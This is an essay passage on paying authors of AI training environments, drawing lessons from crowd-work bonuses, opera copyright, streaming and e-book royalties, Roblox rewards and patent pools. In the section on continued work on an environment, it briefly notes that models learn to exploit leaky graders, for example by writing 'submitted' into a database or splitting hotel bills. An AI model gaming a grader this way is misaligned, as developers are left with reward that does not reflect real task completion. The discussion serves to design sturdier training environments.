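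The last figure counts people who admitted using AI, so it doesn't show what share of answers AI wrote. Models have since become much more capable, and some can now fill in a form without help. The true share is probably higher today on tasks where nobody tries to prevent AI use.

Bonuses for quality could lead more workers to use language models. In the follow-up, summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another, and workers who were asked not to use one left out more of the essential information. A bonus for good summaries would therefore often reward the use of a model. Gold questions don't help if a chatbot can answer them, and paying workers for agreeing with one another can favor those who use the same chatbot.

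If workers use a chatbot to label preference data, the developer may be paying to train its model on another model's outputs. Copying a grader written by a chatbot into a training environment creates a more specific problem, because a similar model may later attempt the task and make the same errors that the grader does not catch.

### From ten-minute tasks to a week's work

Almost all of these experiments used work that researchers could score. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns that findings about pay and quality depend on being able to score the work, which is often not possible in social science. Ho and colleagues knew every spelling mistake in their task because they had inserted them all. Graders can't be scored this way because nobody has a complete list of the ways to cheat a new one.

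Buyers could test reviewers by planting flaws in environments, much as they could plant wrong answer keys among exam questions, but reviewers see few items. If one item in ten is gold, an annotator who makes 100 comparisons a day meets ten gold questions daily. At the same rate, a reviewer who examines two environments a week would need almost a year to meet ten planted flaws. There is no obvious equivalent for authors, since a buyer can't hide a known answer inside an environment that the author is inventing.

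Experts also have few peers whose work can be compared with theirs. An employer on Mechanical Turk can show the same image to five people for a few cents each, but paying five specialists in pension law to build the same environment would multiply its cost by five. Their environments would also differ in so many legitimate ways that agreement between them would be a poor measure of quality. Peer comparison is more practical for narrow judgments about finished work, such as whether an instruction has only one reasonable reading. GPQA's bonuses for agreement between experts applied to judgments of roughly that scope.

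An expert also has more money at stake, and that doesn't always improve performance. In an experiment in Madurai, India, summarized by the consultancy Zviran, researchers offered 87 people 4, 40 or 400 rupees for doing well at games of skill and memory. The largest sum was worth nearly five months' pay, according to the summary, and the people who could win it did worst. Nerves matter less to an expert who has a week to correct her mistakes. Large sums are more likely to distort her work by giving her a financial reason not to admit a flaw, as with the $5,000 prizes for Humanity's Last Exam.

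The certainty and timing of payment may matter more to authors than pressure does. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, workers made less effort for a chance of a payment than for a certain payment with the same average value. They also slowed down when the money would arrive two or four weeks later. A prize is uncertain, and a royalty is usually both uncertain and delayed.

A professional reputation matters to an expert much as an approval rating matters to a crowd worker. The workers Ho and colleagues studied took more care when they feared rejection, and an accountant with a reputation to protect may need no bonus to do the same. The workers also took more care when they weren't sure what would satisfy the employer. Those who had to find "25%" of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more than those who had to find five, although the two targets were practically identical. If a vendor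 publishes its exact acceptance tests, authors know when they can stop. Keeping the tests secret might produce better graders, but an author who loses a week's pay, far more than the crowd workers' 50 cents, because of a rule she couldn't see may not come back.

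## Royalties and pay per use in music, books and games

Royalties are usually uncertain and late, but opera composers in Napoleonic Italy wrote more and better operas once they could earn money from later performances. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020), which documents this, is probably the best evidence that lasting rights can improve creative work.

### Italian opera before and after copyright

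Before copyright, an Italian theater paid a composer a fee for a new opera, and other theaters could then copy the score and perform it without paying him. He earned no more from an opera that ran for thirty years than from one that audiences soon forgot. Like an environment author paid a flat fee, he had a financial reason to finish each opera quickly and start the next.

Copyright let the composer charge for repeat performances during his lifetime, and let his heirs do so for ten years after his death. Theaters still paid a fee for new operas, so the Italian evidence is about a fee plus a royalty, which leaves the composer with much less risk than a royalty alone.

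Lombardy and Venetia, the states around Milan and Venice, adopted copyright in 1801 under French influence. The French gained control of the other Italian states later and introduced the civil code of 1804, which did not include copyright. Whether a state's composers got copyright therefore depended on the timing of Napoleon's victories and had little to do with the state's enthusiasm for opera.

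Giorcelli and Moser compare the change in Lombardy and Venetia with the change in six other states. Suppose new operas rose from two a year to five in a state with copyright, and from two to three in a state without it. Copyright would account for two of the three extra operas in this comparison, because one would probably have appeared anyway.

"Copyrights and Creativity: Evidence from Italian Opera in the Napoleonic Age" found that copyright led to a significant increase in the number of new operas. The new operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and how long they lasted. But extending copyright further beyond the composer's death brought no benefit.

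Discounting may explain why the extensions had no effect. If a composer expects $100 a year from an opera and discounts later income by 10% a year, thirty years of payments are worth $943 to him at the start. Another ten years add only $35. A royalty on a training environment could probably end after a few years without losing much of its effect, especially since the task may be too easy for newer models by then.

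The comparison has weaknesses. Only two states had the new right, and they were home to La Scala and La Fenice, two of the most important opera houses in Europe. French rule changed much else besides copyright, and it may have affected theaters in Milan and Naples differently. Any composer who left Naples for Milan would also raise output in one group and lower it in the other, so the comparison would overstate how much copyright added to Italian opera as a whole. The operas may have lasted partly because publishers had more reason to promote works they could charge for.

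Copyright rewarded composers for work that theaters wanted to stage again. This kind of reward improves quality only if the people choosing the work can recognize it. An opera's audience can hear whether it is good, but a laboratory might use an environment for a year without noticing that its grader is leaky, and the author would collect royalties throughout.

### Dividing a subscription

A theater paid for a particular opera, but a subscriber to a music service pays a fixed fee and can play anything. The service has to decide how much of the money each artist gets. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, study the two main methods. Under the pro rata method, all fees go into a common pool and each artist gets a share equal to their share of all plays:

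$$\text{payment} = \text{pool} \times \frac{\text{plays of the artist}}{\text{all plays}}$$

Under the user-centric method, the service divides each subscriber's fee separately among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each and the service keeps nothing. One plays artist X 90 times, and the other plays artist Y 10 times. If the service pools the fees and divides them by number of plays, X gets 90% of the $20, or $18, although Y's listener paid as much as X's. If it instead divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, X and Y get $10 each.

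Now someone opens a third account for $10 and has a bot play artist Z 900 times. The pool grows to $30, but the total rises to 1,000 plays, so each play is worth three cents.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, no bot | $18 | $2 | – |
| Separate fees, no bot | $10 | $10 | – |
| Common pool, with bot | $2.70 | $0.30 | $27 |
| Separate fees, with bot | $10 | $10 | $10 |

If the bot's owner is also Z, he makes $17 at the expense of X and Y. If the service instead divides each subscriber's fee separately, he only gets his own $10 back, or less if the service keeps a share.

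A bot can be profitable while playing much less than this. On a large service that keeps 30% of the fees, an account earns more than it costs once it plays about 1.4 times as much music as the average subscriber, as many real people do.

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, prove that the common pool is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof. Fake accounts can bring in more than they cost, and an artist can profit by paying real subscribers' fees in return for plays. Separate division is both fraud-proof and bribery-proof. They also show that finding the small group of artists who may be gaining most from fake accounts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Real services have other clues, such as payment details and internet addresses, so detection is more feasible than this result suggests.

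Separate division also has a drawback: unequal pay per play. In the example, Y earns $1 a play and X earns 11 cents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that caps the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per play can be defrauded.

The paper's proposal narrows the gap by having the service take more of its cut from people who listen less. With a 30% cut, the three accounts in the example leave $21 for artists. Dividing each account's fee separately, with the same cut from each, would pay X, Y and Z $7 each. The new rule pays X $9.90, Y $1.10 and Z $10, so the bot's owner breaks even at best. Among the fraud-proof rules tested on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, this one came closest to equal pay per play.

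All of this assumes that whoever runs the fake accounts pays the full fee for each one. Someone who plays his own songs from stolen accounts pays no fee, so he can profit under any of these rules.

### Who gets the money

A common pool pays more to artists whose fans listen a lot than they would get if each subscriber's fee were divided separately. The Finnish Music Publishers Association examined data from Spotify's paying subscribers in Finland in 2017. According to Quartz, the top 0.4% of artists received about 10% of the revenue, so they earned on average about 25 times as much as the average artist. Dividing each fee separately would have cut their share to about 5.6%, or about 14 times the average per artist.

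In a larger study with similar results, *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024) analyzed 890 million plays by more than 150,000 people in France over one year. They found that dividing each subscriber's fee separately would take money mainly from superstars, new releases, and rap and hip-hop. They also tested an "artist-centric" method, intended to favor professional artists, and found that it did little for them.

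The effect on the least popular artists is less clear. iGroove's *User-centric distribution model*, a music company's summary of another French study, reports that these artists would gain the most in percentage terms, though the sums are small. Moreau and colleagues found that they would lose. The result probably depends on who listens to them, because an obscure artist gains from dividing each subscriber's fee separately only if her listeners play little else.

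All these studies assume that listening and the list of artists stay the same, but a star who loses money might leave. Duke Fuqua's *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?* describes a model in which a service whose biggest stars are popular with heavy listeners does better with a common pool, and may not survive if it divides each subscriber's fee separately.

How a music service divides its royalty pool affects how concentrated artists' earnings are, but it can't make them equal while listeners prefer the same few artists. If several laboratories paid environment authors from a common pool, the laboratory that ran the most rollouts would largely decide where the others' money went.

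### Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did the same as the bot owner in the example, but on a much larger scale. According to AI Musicpreneur, he used 1,040 bot accounts that each played about 636 songs a day, enough to fill 24 hours if each song lasts two and a quarter minutes. Together, the accounts made 661,440 plays a day and brought in an estimated $1.2 million a year, or half a cent per play. Each account therefore earned about $95 a month, while an individual subscription cost around $10.

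He later expanded and at times had up to 10,000 accounts, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M in fraudulent* (2026). WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the accounts made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023.

A single song with hundreds of thousands of plays a day and no fans would have attracted attention. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Smith therefore used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks. Spread over 200,000 tracks, 661,440 plays a day come to about three per track. Nobody needed to like the music, and it may have had hardly any listeners.

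The scheme lasted from 2017 to 2024. A distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), but he denied it and the payments continued. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties in the US, stopped paying him in early 2023.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to give up about $8.1 million. On October 6, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls this the first US conviction for streaming fraud. An industry group had told the court that people try this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk in it, a perception that one conviction after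 seven years may not change.

### AI tracks and minimum plays

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer, a French music service, now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, they make up more than half of all new tracks. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If AI-generated tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, then fraudulent plays of AI music make up 1.7% of all plays on the service.

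The company sells its detection software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But Ghosh and colleagues cite an older estimate of similar size, which puts the industry's losses from all streaming fraud at $300 million a year, about 1% of streaming revenue.

A service that paid a flat fee for each acceptable upload would be paying for 90,000 AI tracks a day. Paying per play, unlike Prime Intellect's bounties, protects against this, because someone who floods the service with unwanted AI music earns almost nothing unless he also fakes the listening.

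Deezer removes plays from the royalty calculation when it detects manipulation, and it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It has also begun to delete AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. IMPALA, which represents independent labels in Europe, said in *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry* (2025) that the industry's efforts against fraud had had limited success.

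Another defense is to pay nothing for tracks with few plays. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. At half a cent per play, the owner of a track below the threshold loses less than $5 a year.

The threshold stops people from collecting a few cents on each of a huge number of tracks, but it would hardly have stopped Smith. His 1,040 accounts could make about 241 million plays a year, enough to give 241,000 tracks 1,000 plays each, or fewer than three a day. A threshold also takes money from honest artists with very small audiences. In the same way, a threshold for training environments would take money from an expert who wrote a sound task about a rare kind of insurance claim, if laboratories seldom needed to run the task.

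### Kindle Unlimited moves from borrows to pages

A music service usually counts a play once someone has listened for a minimum time, so a short song and a long one earn the same. Amazon had a similar rule for Kindle Unlimited, its e-book subscription service, and found that the rule encouraged very short books.

Until July 2015, Amazon paid self-published authors from a monthly fund each time a subscriber got past 10% of a borrowed book. That meant 30 pages of a 300-page novel but only one page of a 10-page story, so the author of a short story could earn the fee almost as soon as someone opened the file. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) describes authors who worked this out and published 10-page stories. The novelist Hugh Howey recalls in *Why KU Short Fiction Still Makes Sense* planning serials and deciding to write at least 6 to 12 shorter pieces alongside each novel.

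On July 1, 2015, Amazon began dividing the fund by pages read. In its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reproduces, Amazon said that authors had asked for payments that better reflected the length of books and how much of them customers read. A page counts only the first time a customer reads it.

The table uses assumed fees of $1.30 per borrow under the old rule and half a cent per page under the new one, roughly the rates at the time.

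| Book and reader | Paid per borrow | Paid per page |
|---|---|---|
| 10-page story, finished | $1.30 | $0.05 |
| 300-page novel, abandoned on page 40 | $1.30 | $0.20 |
| 300-page novel, finished | $1.30 | $1.50 |
| Same novel as ten 30-page episodes, all finished | $13.00 | $1.50 |
| 600-page novel, finished | $1.30 | $3.00 |

Cutting a novel into ten episodes multiplied the author's income by ten under the old rule, but makes no difference under the new one as long as readers get to the end. A dull opening now costs an author more, because readers who give up early bring in very little.

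Some writers of longer fiction did well. According to Overland, the crime writer J. A. Konrath earned $2,892 from one novel, *Whiskey Sour*, in July 2015, and wrote on his blog that he benefited because people tend to finish the book. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* predicted that writers of short fiction, serials and children's books would lose. It called the change unfair to children's authors because nobody can judge an illustrated book by its page count.

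The new rule also gave authors a reason to pad their books. Some packed old books into the back of new ones, a practice known as book stuffing. Others put a link near the front that jumped to the last page, because Amazon's system at first counted everything before the furthest point reached as read. A single tap on the link could earn the author several dollars.

Amazon responded with more rules. It calculates a standard page count, so larger type and wider spacing don't increase the payment. In 2016, it capped payment at 3,000 pages per book for each customer, and in 2018 it limited bonus material to about a tenth of a book.

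At half a cent per page, a book at the cap still earns $15 from one customer, more than the $9.99 a monthly subscription cost. Kindle Unlimited also pays from a common pool, so it has the same weakness as music streaming. Counting only the first reading helps, because a bot can't earn more by rereading a book. Its owner needs a supply of new books, much as Smith needed new songs.

Almost all of this evidence comes from authors' own accounts, which may not be typical. The accounts are still convincing about the direction of the change, because authors changed the length of their books soon after Amazon changed what it paid for. An environment author whose pay depended on the number of steps in a rollout would have the same reason to add pointless forms to an expense-claim task.

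### Ten minutes on Roblox

Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, has a scheme that is much harder to exploit with fake accounts. According to Roblox's *Creator Rewards*, since July 2025 a game's creator has earned 5 Robux, the platform's currency, for each qualifying player who spends at least ten minutes in the game on a given day. Each player can generate rewards for the creators of up to three games a day.

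Roblox describes these as the first three games the player launches, but in one of its examples, the player briefly tries two games and neither visit uses up one of the three places. A game that the player opens later still earns the reward.

A player counts only if they have spent at least $9.99 on Roblox in the past 60 days. New players and those returning after a long absence don't count for their first 60 days. Roblox also bans bots and tricks that inflate playing time.

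The spending requirement probably does more than the ban to deter fake players. In 60 days, a fake player can earn its owner at most 3 × 5 × 60 = 900 Robux. Roblox buys Robux back from creators for roughly 0.4 cents each, so the 900 are worth less than $4, and the account has to spend $9.99 to qualify. The owner could spend the purchased Robux in his own games, but he would still lose money because Roblox keeps a share and sells Robux for much more than it pays for them.

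| Scheme | Cost of one fake account | What it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Music streaming, at Smith's 636 plays a day | About $10 a month | About $95 a month |
| Kindle Unlimited, one book at the page cap | $9.99 a month | About $15 |
| Roblox daily rewards | $9.99 every 60 days | Less than $4 every 60 days |

Roblox also pays creators for bringing in players, with a similar safeguard. A creator receives 35% of the first $100 that a new or returning player spends within 60 days. A share of revenue is hard to fake profitably because the fraudster has to supply the revenue. A creator who spends $100 through a fake new account gets only $35 back.

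The daily reward still affects how people build games. Creators have a reason to keep a bored player until the ten minutes are up, and a prize for waiting costs them almost nothing. They gain nothing from padding a game beyond that point, because three hours of play earn no more than ten minutes. They also benefit if players open their game early in the day, before other games take the three places. A game that appeals mostly to children without pocket money earns very little from the scheme, however much they enjoy it.

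Roblox publishes the formula it uses to pay creators. It dropped an earlier program that also paid for engagement, partly because creators couldn't tell which actions raised their earnings. Publishing the formula is less risky for Roblox than it would be for a buyer of environments, because someone who knows Roblox's formula still can't make money by creating fake players.

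## Inventors' shares and licence royalties in patents

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. The owner, often the inventor's employer, can license the patent, which means letting a company use the invention in return for payment. Many universities and companies promise inventors a share of this income, much as a vendor might promise an environment author a share of what laboratories pay for her work. Unlike a Roblox game, which players judge within minutes, a patented invention can take years to earn anything.

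### Do inventors respond to a larger share?

Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, American universities that patent federally funded research must share the royalties with the inventors, but each university sets the inventors' share. Lach and Schankerman (2008), in *Incentives and invention in universities*, used the differences between universities to test whether a larger share leads to more licence income.

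In data from 102 universities for 1991 to 1999, the inventor's expected share of license income ranged from 20% to 97%. Among private universities, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 45% more license income, after adjusting for size, academic quality and earlier patenting. Among public universities the difference was 19%, which could have been due to chance. Most of the extra income came from more valuable licenses rather than more licenses.

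With an effect this large, a university would earn more by giving inventors a larger share. Suppose a private university earns $1 million from licenses, gives inventors 40% and keeps $600,000. If raising their share to 50% increased license income by 45%, the university would keep $725,000. But some of the gain seems to come from attracting inventive professors from elsewhere. If competing universities raised inventors' shares too, Lach and Schankerman's estimates imply that income would rise by only about 20%, and the university would still keep about $600,000.

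In *How Do Patent Incentives Affect University Researchers?*, Ouellette and Tutt (2020) traced this result, which would otherwise be strong evidence for royalties, to coding errors. They collected the policies of 152 universities over a longer period, including many changes. For example, Caltech raised the inventor's share from 15% to 25% in 1994, and the University of Iowa raised it from 25% to 100% of an invention's initial revenue in 2005. They found no compelling evidence that larger shares increased licence income or any other outcome they examined.

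Their method is also more convincing than Lach and Schankerman's, which had to rely mainly on comparing different universities because few in the sample had changed the inventors' share. Such comparisons can mislead if generous universities differ in other ways. Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, in *The Disclosure and Licensing of University Inventions*, found that universities with stronger faculties tended to give inventors less.

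A larger share may have little effect because most inventions earn little. Jensen and Thursby (2001), in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed the licensing offices of 62 American research universities and found that a university's top five inventions brought in 78% of its license revenue on average. If a professor thinks her idea has a 1% chance of earning $1 million, raising her share by ten percentage points is worth an average of $1,000 to her, which gives her little reason to change her research.

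### When professors lose their rights

Norway made a much bigger change in 2003. Until then, its university researchers had full rights to their inventions, an arrangement known as the professor's privilege. The reform gave universities most of the rights, as is typical in the US. Using data on Norwegian workers, firms and patents, Hvide and Jones (2018) found that university researchers started companies and patented inventions at about half the previous rate after the reform. The quality of their start-ups and patents also declined.

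This doesn't necessarily contradict Ouellette and Tutt. Norwegian professors lost most of the proceeds, rather than ten or twenty percentage points, and they also lost control over who could use their inventions. A professor who wanted to start a company now had to reach an agreement with her university first.

Germany transferred patent rights from professors to universities in 2002, and the number of patented university inventions fell there too. However, a study quoted in the blog post *patenting incentives in universities* (2015) found that professors with industry connections patented less after the change, while those without them patented more. A plausible explanation is that the professors without connections had nobody to pay for a patent or find a buyer until the universities took over. Environment authors may differ in the same way. A tax lawyer who knows people at several laboratories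 might do best by keeping the rights to her work, whereas one who knows nobody might earn more from a small share of a vendor's sales.

Some of the decline in Norway and Germany could be due to professors reporting fewer of their inventions. A professor who has to hand over most of the proceeds may keep an idea to herself, or let a company patent it without naming her. Patent records would then show less invention even though she was as inventive as before. The fall in quality doesn't rule this out, since professors have the most reason to hide their best ideas. Licensing managers told Jensen and Thursby that persuading faculty to report inventions was a major challenge.

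The same problem would affect a vendor that experimented with royalties. If it doubled the authors' share and then received better environments, the reason could be that the authors worked harder or that they stopped selling their best work to a competitor. The vendor would gain either way, but the laboratories would get better training data only in the first case.

At 44 of the universities Lach and Schankerman (2003) studied, the inventor's percentage fell as an invention earned more, from an average of 53% in the lowest bracket to 30% above $1 million. They point out that this rewards many small inventions over one valuable one. Suppose inventors receive 50% of the first $100,000 from each invention and 30% of the rest. One invention that earns $1 million brings its inventor $320,000, but ten that earn $100,000 each bring $500,000. An author paid on a similar scale would have a reason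 to split an accounting environment into ten pieces and sell them separately.

### Japanese companies and their inventors

Japanese companies have traditionally paid employees a small fixed sum for a patent. In the early 2000s, court decisions pushed many to add payments linked to an invention's revenue. Onishi (2013), in *The effects of compensation plans for employee inventions on R&D productivity*, followed a panel of firms and found that these plans increased the number of highly cited patents but not the number of applications. The effect was strongest in smaller firms, perhaps because an employee there has more influence over whether a product succeeds.

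An earlier study, *Incentive Pay or Windfalls*, found no evidence that the prospect of more money affected the quantity or quality of patents. This may be partly because many inventors hadn't noticed the offer. According to the study's Japanese page, *インセンティブ報酬か「棚からぼた餅」か*, nearly 40% of inventors believed their company had no revenue-based plan when the company said it did. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also tried classifying inventors by their own beliefs about the plan.

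The court decisions provide a better test, because they forced companies to change how they paid inventors for reasons unrelated to the companies' research. *How Do Inventors Respond to Financial Incentives?* (Onishi, Owan and Nagaoka, 2021) found that only industries facing a high risk of lawsuits from inventors adopted or significantly strengthened financial incentives, so the other industries can serve as a comparison group. An earlier version of the study, *企業内研究者に対する金銭的報酬*, associates revenue-based payments with a small improvement in patent quality. It also suggests that they draw inventors away from risky, science-based research toward practical projects that pay off sooner.

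That change could matter more than the small gain in quality. An author who depends on royalties has a reason to build another online-shop environment, which several laboratories will probably license, rather than an unusual one about hospice care, which might find no buyer. A developer that wants variety may have to pay for the hospice environment in advance.

### Why a fixed fee can be better than a royalty

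When both sides know what an invention is worth, a fixed fee has an advantage over a royalty on each unit sold. A royalty raises the cost of making one more unit, so the company makes fewer. A fee the company has already paid doesn't affect how many units it makes.

Suppose a company can sell $x$ units of a product at a price of $100 - x$ dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Without a royalty, it earns the most by selling 40 units at $60 each, for a profit of $1,600. The table compares three ways to pay the patent's owner.

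| Payment | Units sold | Price | Owner receives | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty of $20 per unit | 30 | $70 | $600 | $900 |
| Fixed fee of $650 | 40 | $60 | $650 | $950 |
| 40% of the profit | 40 | $60 | $640 | $960 |

With the fixed fee, the owner and the company are both better off than with the royalty, and customers pay $10 less. A share of the profit works about as well, because the company still wants to maximize total profit.

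Usage-based payment for environments has the same drawback as the royalty. If a laboratory pays for each rollout, it will run fewer of them or skip a useful task because a worse one is free, even though the extra rollouts would have cost the author nothing.

### Unfinished inventions

Most inventions that universities license aren't ready to sell. In Jensen and Thursby's survey, only 12% were ready for practical or commercial use, and 48% were proofs of concept with no prototype. The licensing managers thought 71% needed the inventor's cooperation to succeed. By that stage, the inventor has usually finished the most interesting research and would rather start something new.

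Jensen and Thursby show why a fixed fee fails in this situation. The company can't specify or check how hard the inventor works on development, so she has to want to do it. If she doesn't mind risk, she works until

$$p'(e)\,\alpha\, r\, x = V'(e)$$

Here $e$ is her effort, $p'(e)$ is the increase in the chance of success from a little more effort, and $V'(e)$ is the burden on her of that extra effort. The royalty is $r$ on each of $x$ units, and her share of the university's license income is $\alpha$. The fixed fee doesn't appear because she keeps it whether or not the product succeeds. If $r$ is zero, the left side is zero and she does no work.

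For example, suppose an inventor receives 40% of the license income, and an extra month of her work would raise the product's chance of success from 10% to 30%. If the license pays a fixed fee of $100,000, she gets $40,000 whether or not the product succeeds, so she has no financial reason to spend the month on development. If it instead pays royalties of $500,000 only if the product succeeds, her share would be $200,000, and the extra month would raise her expected income by $40,000.

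A larger fixed fee can make the problem worse if the inventor dislikes risk, because a possible royalty matters less to her when she already has more money. Research funding from the company doesn't solve the problem alone either, since it also arrives whether or not the product succeeds.

A stake in the company, like the share of profit in the table, would motivate the inventor without reducing sales. Jensen and Thursby therefore consider equity better than a royalty in theory, but only 23% of the licenses in their survey included it. Most of the universities capped their stake, often at 10%. Royalties appeared in 84% of licenses and produced 75% of the revenue. Upfront fees also appeared in 84% of licenses, which fits the model's prediction that a good contract for an unfinished invention includes both a fee and a royalty.

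### Continued work on an environment

A training environment is also unfinished if it will need repairs as models learn to exploit it, and a royalty gives its author a reason to make those repairs. But the comparison with inventions is limited, because an environment usually works on the first day, whereas Jensen and Thursby's result applies to inventions that no company would try to sell without the inventor's further help. A laboratory's own engineers can also close many loopholes, such as one that lets a model write "submitted" into the database. The bookkeeper's help is more valuable when the repair needs her professional judgment. If a model starts splitting hotel bills across two claims, for instance, someone has to know whether that is fraud or ordinary practice.

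The laboratory could instead pay her for each repair, say $200 for every loophole she closes. That would cover her time, but authors who left more loopholes in the first version would earn more. The laboratory could avoid this by paying for durability, for example by attacking the grader again after six months and paying $500 if it held up. The author would then gain from careful work at the start as well as from later repairs. Similarly, 58% of the university licenses in Jensen and Thursby's survey included payments for reaching milestones. A durability payment is also less risky for the author than a royalty, because it doesn't depend on how many customers the vendor finds.

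### Five hundred small royalties

A laboratory that promises one author 0.1% of the revenue from a model trained on her environment gives up little. If 500 authors get the same terms, the laboratory gives away half of that revenue before paying for chips or staff, and with 1,000 authors it gives away all of it.

Economists call this accumulation royalty stacking. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro described it in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007), using products such as mobile phones, which depend on very many patents. They argued that a court order for infringing one patent can stop sales of the whole product. A company that has already built the product may therefore pay far more for a minor patent than it would have paid when it could still choose another design.

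Stacking can hurt the patent owners too. Suppose the product in the earlier example needs patents from $n$ different owners, and each owner independently sets the royalty that earns it the most. Each ignores the sales that the others lose because of its royalty. The total royalty is then $80n/(n+1)$ dollars per unit.

| Owners | Total royalty per unit | Units sold | Income shared by the owners | Company keeps |
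|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
| 3 | $60 | 10 | $600 | $100 |
| 9 | $72 | 4 | $288 | $16 |
| 19 | $76 | 2 | $152 | $4 |

If nineteen owners agreed to charge a combined $40, they would earn more than five times as much as they do by charging separately, and the company would sell ten times as many units.

Economists and lawyers disagree about how often this happens. In *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014), Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett estimated that patent owners' demands could add up to more than $120 on a $400 phone, or 30% of the price. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018) estimated that patent owners actually collected about 3.4% of the value of the phones sold. Much of the gap exists because phone makers negotiate discounts and often exchange patent rights instead of paying. The lower figure leaves out the cost of those exchanges, and it can't count products that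 companies never launched. Still, it makes an industry-wide crisis in phones seem unlikely.

Environment authors probably have less bargaining power than owners of essential patents. If one expense task is priced too high, a laboratory can usually buy another, while a phone maker can't replace a patent that every phone on the network must use. But after training, an author who still has a claim could demand much more than the task was worth, because the laboratory can't simply remove one task from a finished model. The laboratory can avoid this by settling the terms before it trains the model. It can also promise authors a fixed combined share of revenue, such as 2%, so that adding an author changes how they divide the money but not the total the laboratory pays.

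### Dividing a pool by counting patents

Patent owners use a similar arrangement called a patent pool, in which they offer their patents to manufacturers as a package at one price and divide the income. This removes the stacking problem within the pool, but the members need a rule for dividing the money. Valuing each patent is expensive and invites disputes, so some pools, including the one for the MPEG-2 video format, have divided the income largely by the number of patents each member contributes.

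Dividing a pool's royalties by patent count rewards members for having more patents, whether or not they have more inventions. If a pool earns $1 million from ten patents, two from company A and eight from company B, A receives $200,000. If A had divided one of its inventions into five narrower patents, it would have 6 of 14 patents and receive about $429,000, with no benefit to anyone who uses the technology. Even if each of the four additional patents cost $30,000, A would gain about $109,000. B has the same reason to divide its own inventions.

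The owner of a single very valuable patent might prefer to stay out of such a pool and charge separately, which brings back some of the royalty stacking. Pools usually hire independent experts to check that each patent is essential, meaning that no product can follow the technical standard without using it. But an essential patent can still cover something minor.

If environment authors shared a pool of royalties according to how many tasks each wrote, a bookkeeper would have a reason to divide one expense claim with 27 checkpoints into 27 tasks. Each task might pass review, but a model trained on them would practice steps such as copying an amount from a receipt without ever having to complete a claim.

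### Patents that aren't essential

Many companies also declare patents essential to a standard without putting them in a pool. ETSI, the European body behind many mobile phone standards, records these declarations but doesn't check whether they are correct. *3G Cellular Standards and Patents* (Goodman and Myers, 2005) reports an expert review of declared patent families (groups of patents on the same invention in different countries) that judged only about a fifth to be essential. The European Commission's *Setting out the EU approach to Standard Essential Patents* (2017) cites studies that put the essential share of declared patents at 10% to 50%.

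Some of this over-declaration is innocent. Companies often declare patents before engineers have finished the standard, and a later draft may drop the feature that a patent covers. A company that fails to declare an essential patent can also get into legal trouble, whereas declaring too many usually has few consequences. But a long list also helps in negotiations, and some companies work to make it longer. *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) found that companies applied for patents of low technical merit just before standards meetings, then sent the inventors to the meetings to argue for including the patented technology.

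Over-declaration inflates raw patent counts and makes them an unfair basis for dividing royalties. If two companies each declare 1,000 patents, but only 500 of the first company's and 100 of the second's are essential, a split based on declared patents gives both the same share.

A pool of environments could discourage padding by checking a random sample of each author's tasks and multiplying her task count by the share that pass. If an author submits 100 sound tasks and 100 worthless ones, on average half of the sample will fail and she will be credited with 100 tasks, so the padding earns her nothing. A small sample is enough for an author with hundreds of tasks, but the method works only for flaws that the checker can find.

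## Proposals to pay data authors by use or contribution

Several proposals for AI would pay people according to how much their data adds to a model or how much revenue it helps to earn, rather than by counting contributions as some patent pools do. Most concern internet users or the owners of books and pictures, but a laboratory could apply the same rules to training environments.

### Data as labor

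Internet companies typically offer free services in exchange for their users' data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that this is a bad bargain. They say companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that they can collect. If companies treated data as labor, people would earn money for it and have a reason to produce more and better data.

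Part of the argument is that free data comes from the wrong people. The person who took a photograph usually knows best what it shows, but an AI developer is more likely to pay a stranger on Mechanical Turk to label it. Data about skilled work is especially scarce, because workers expect to be paid and employers won't hand over internal files for free. That point seems to have been right, since laboratories now pay lawyers and doctors to supply this kind of data.

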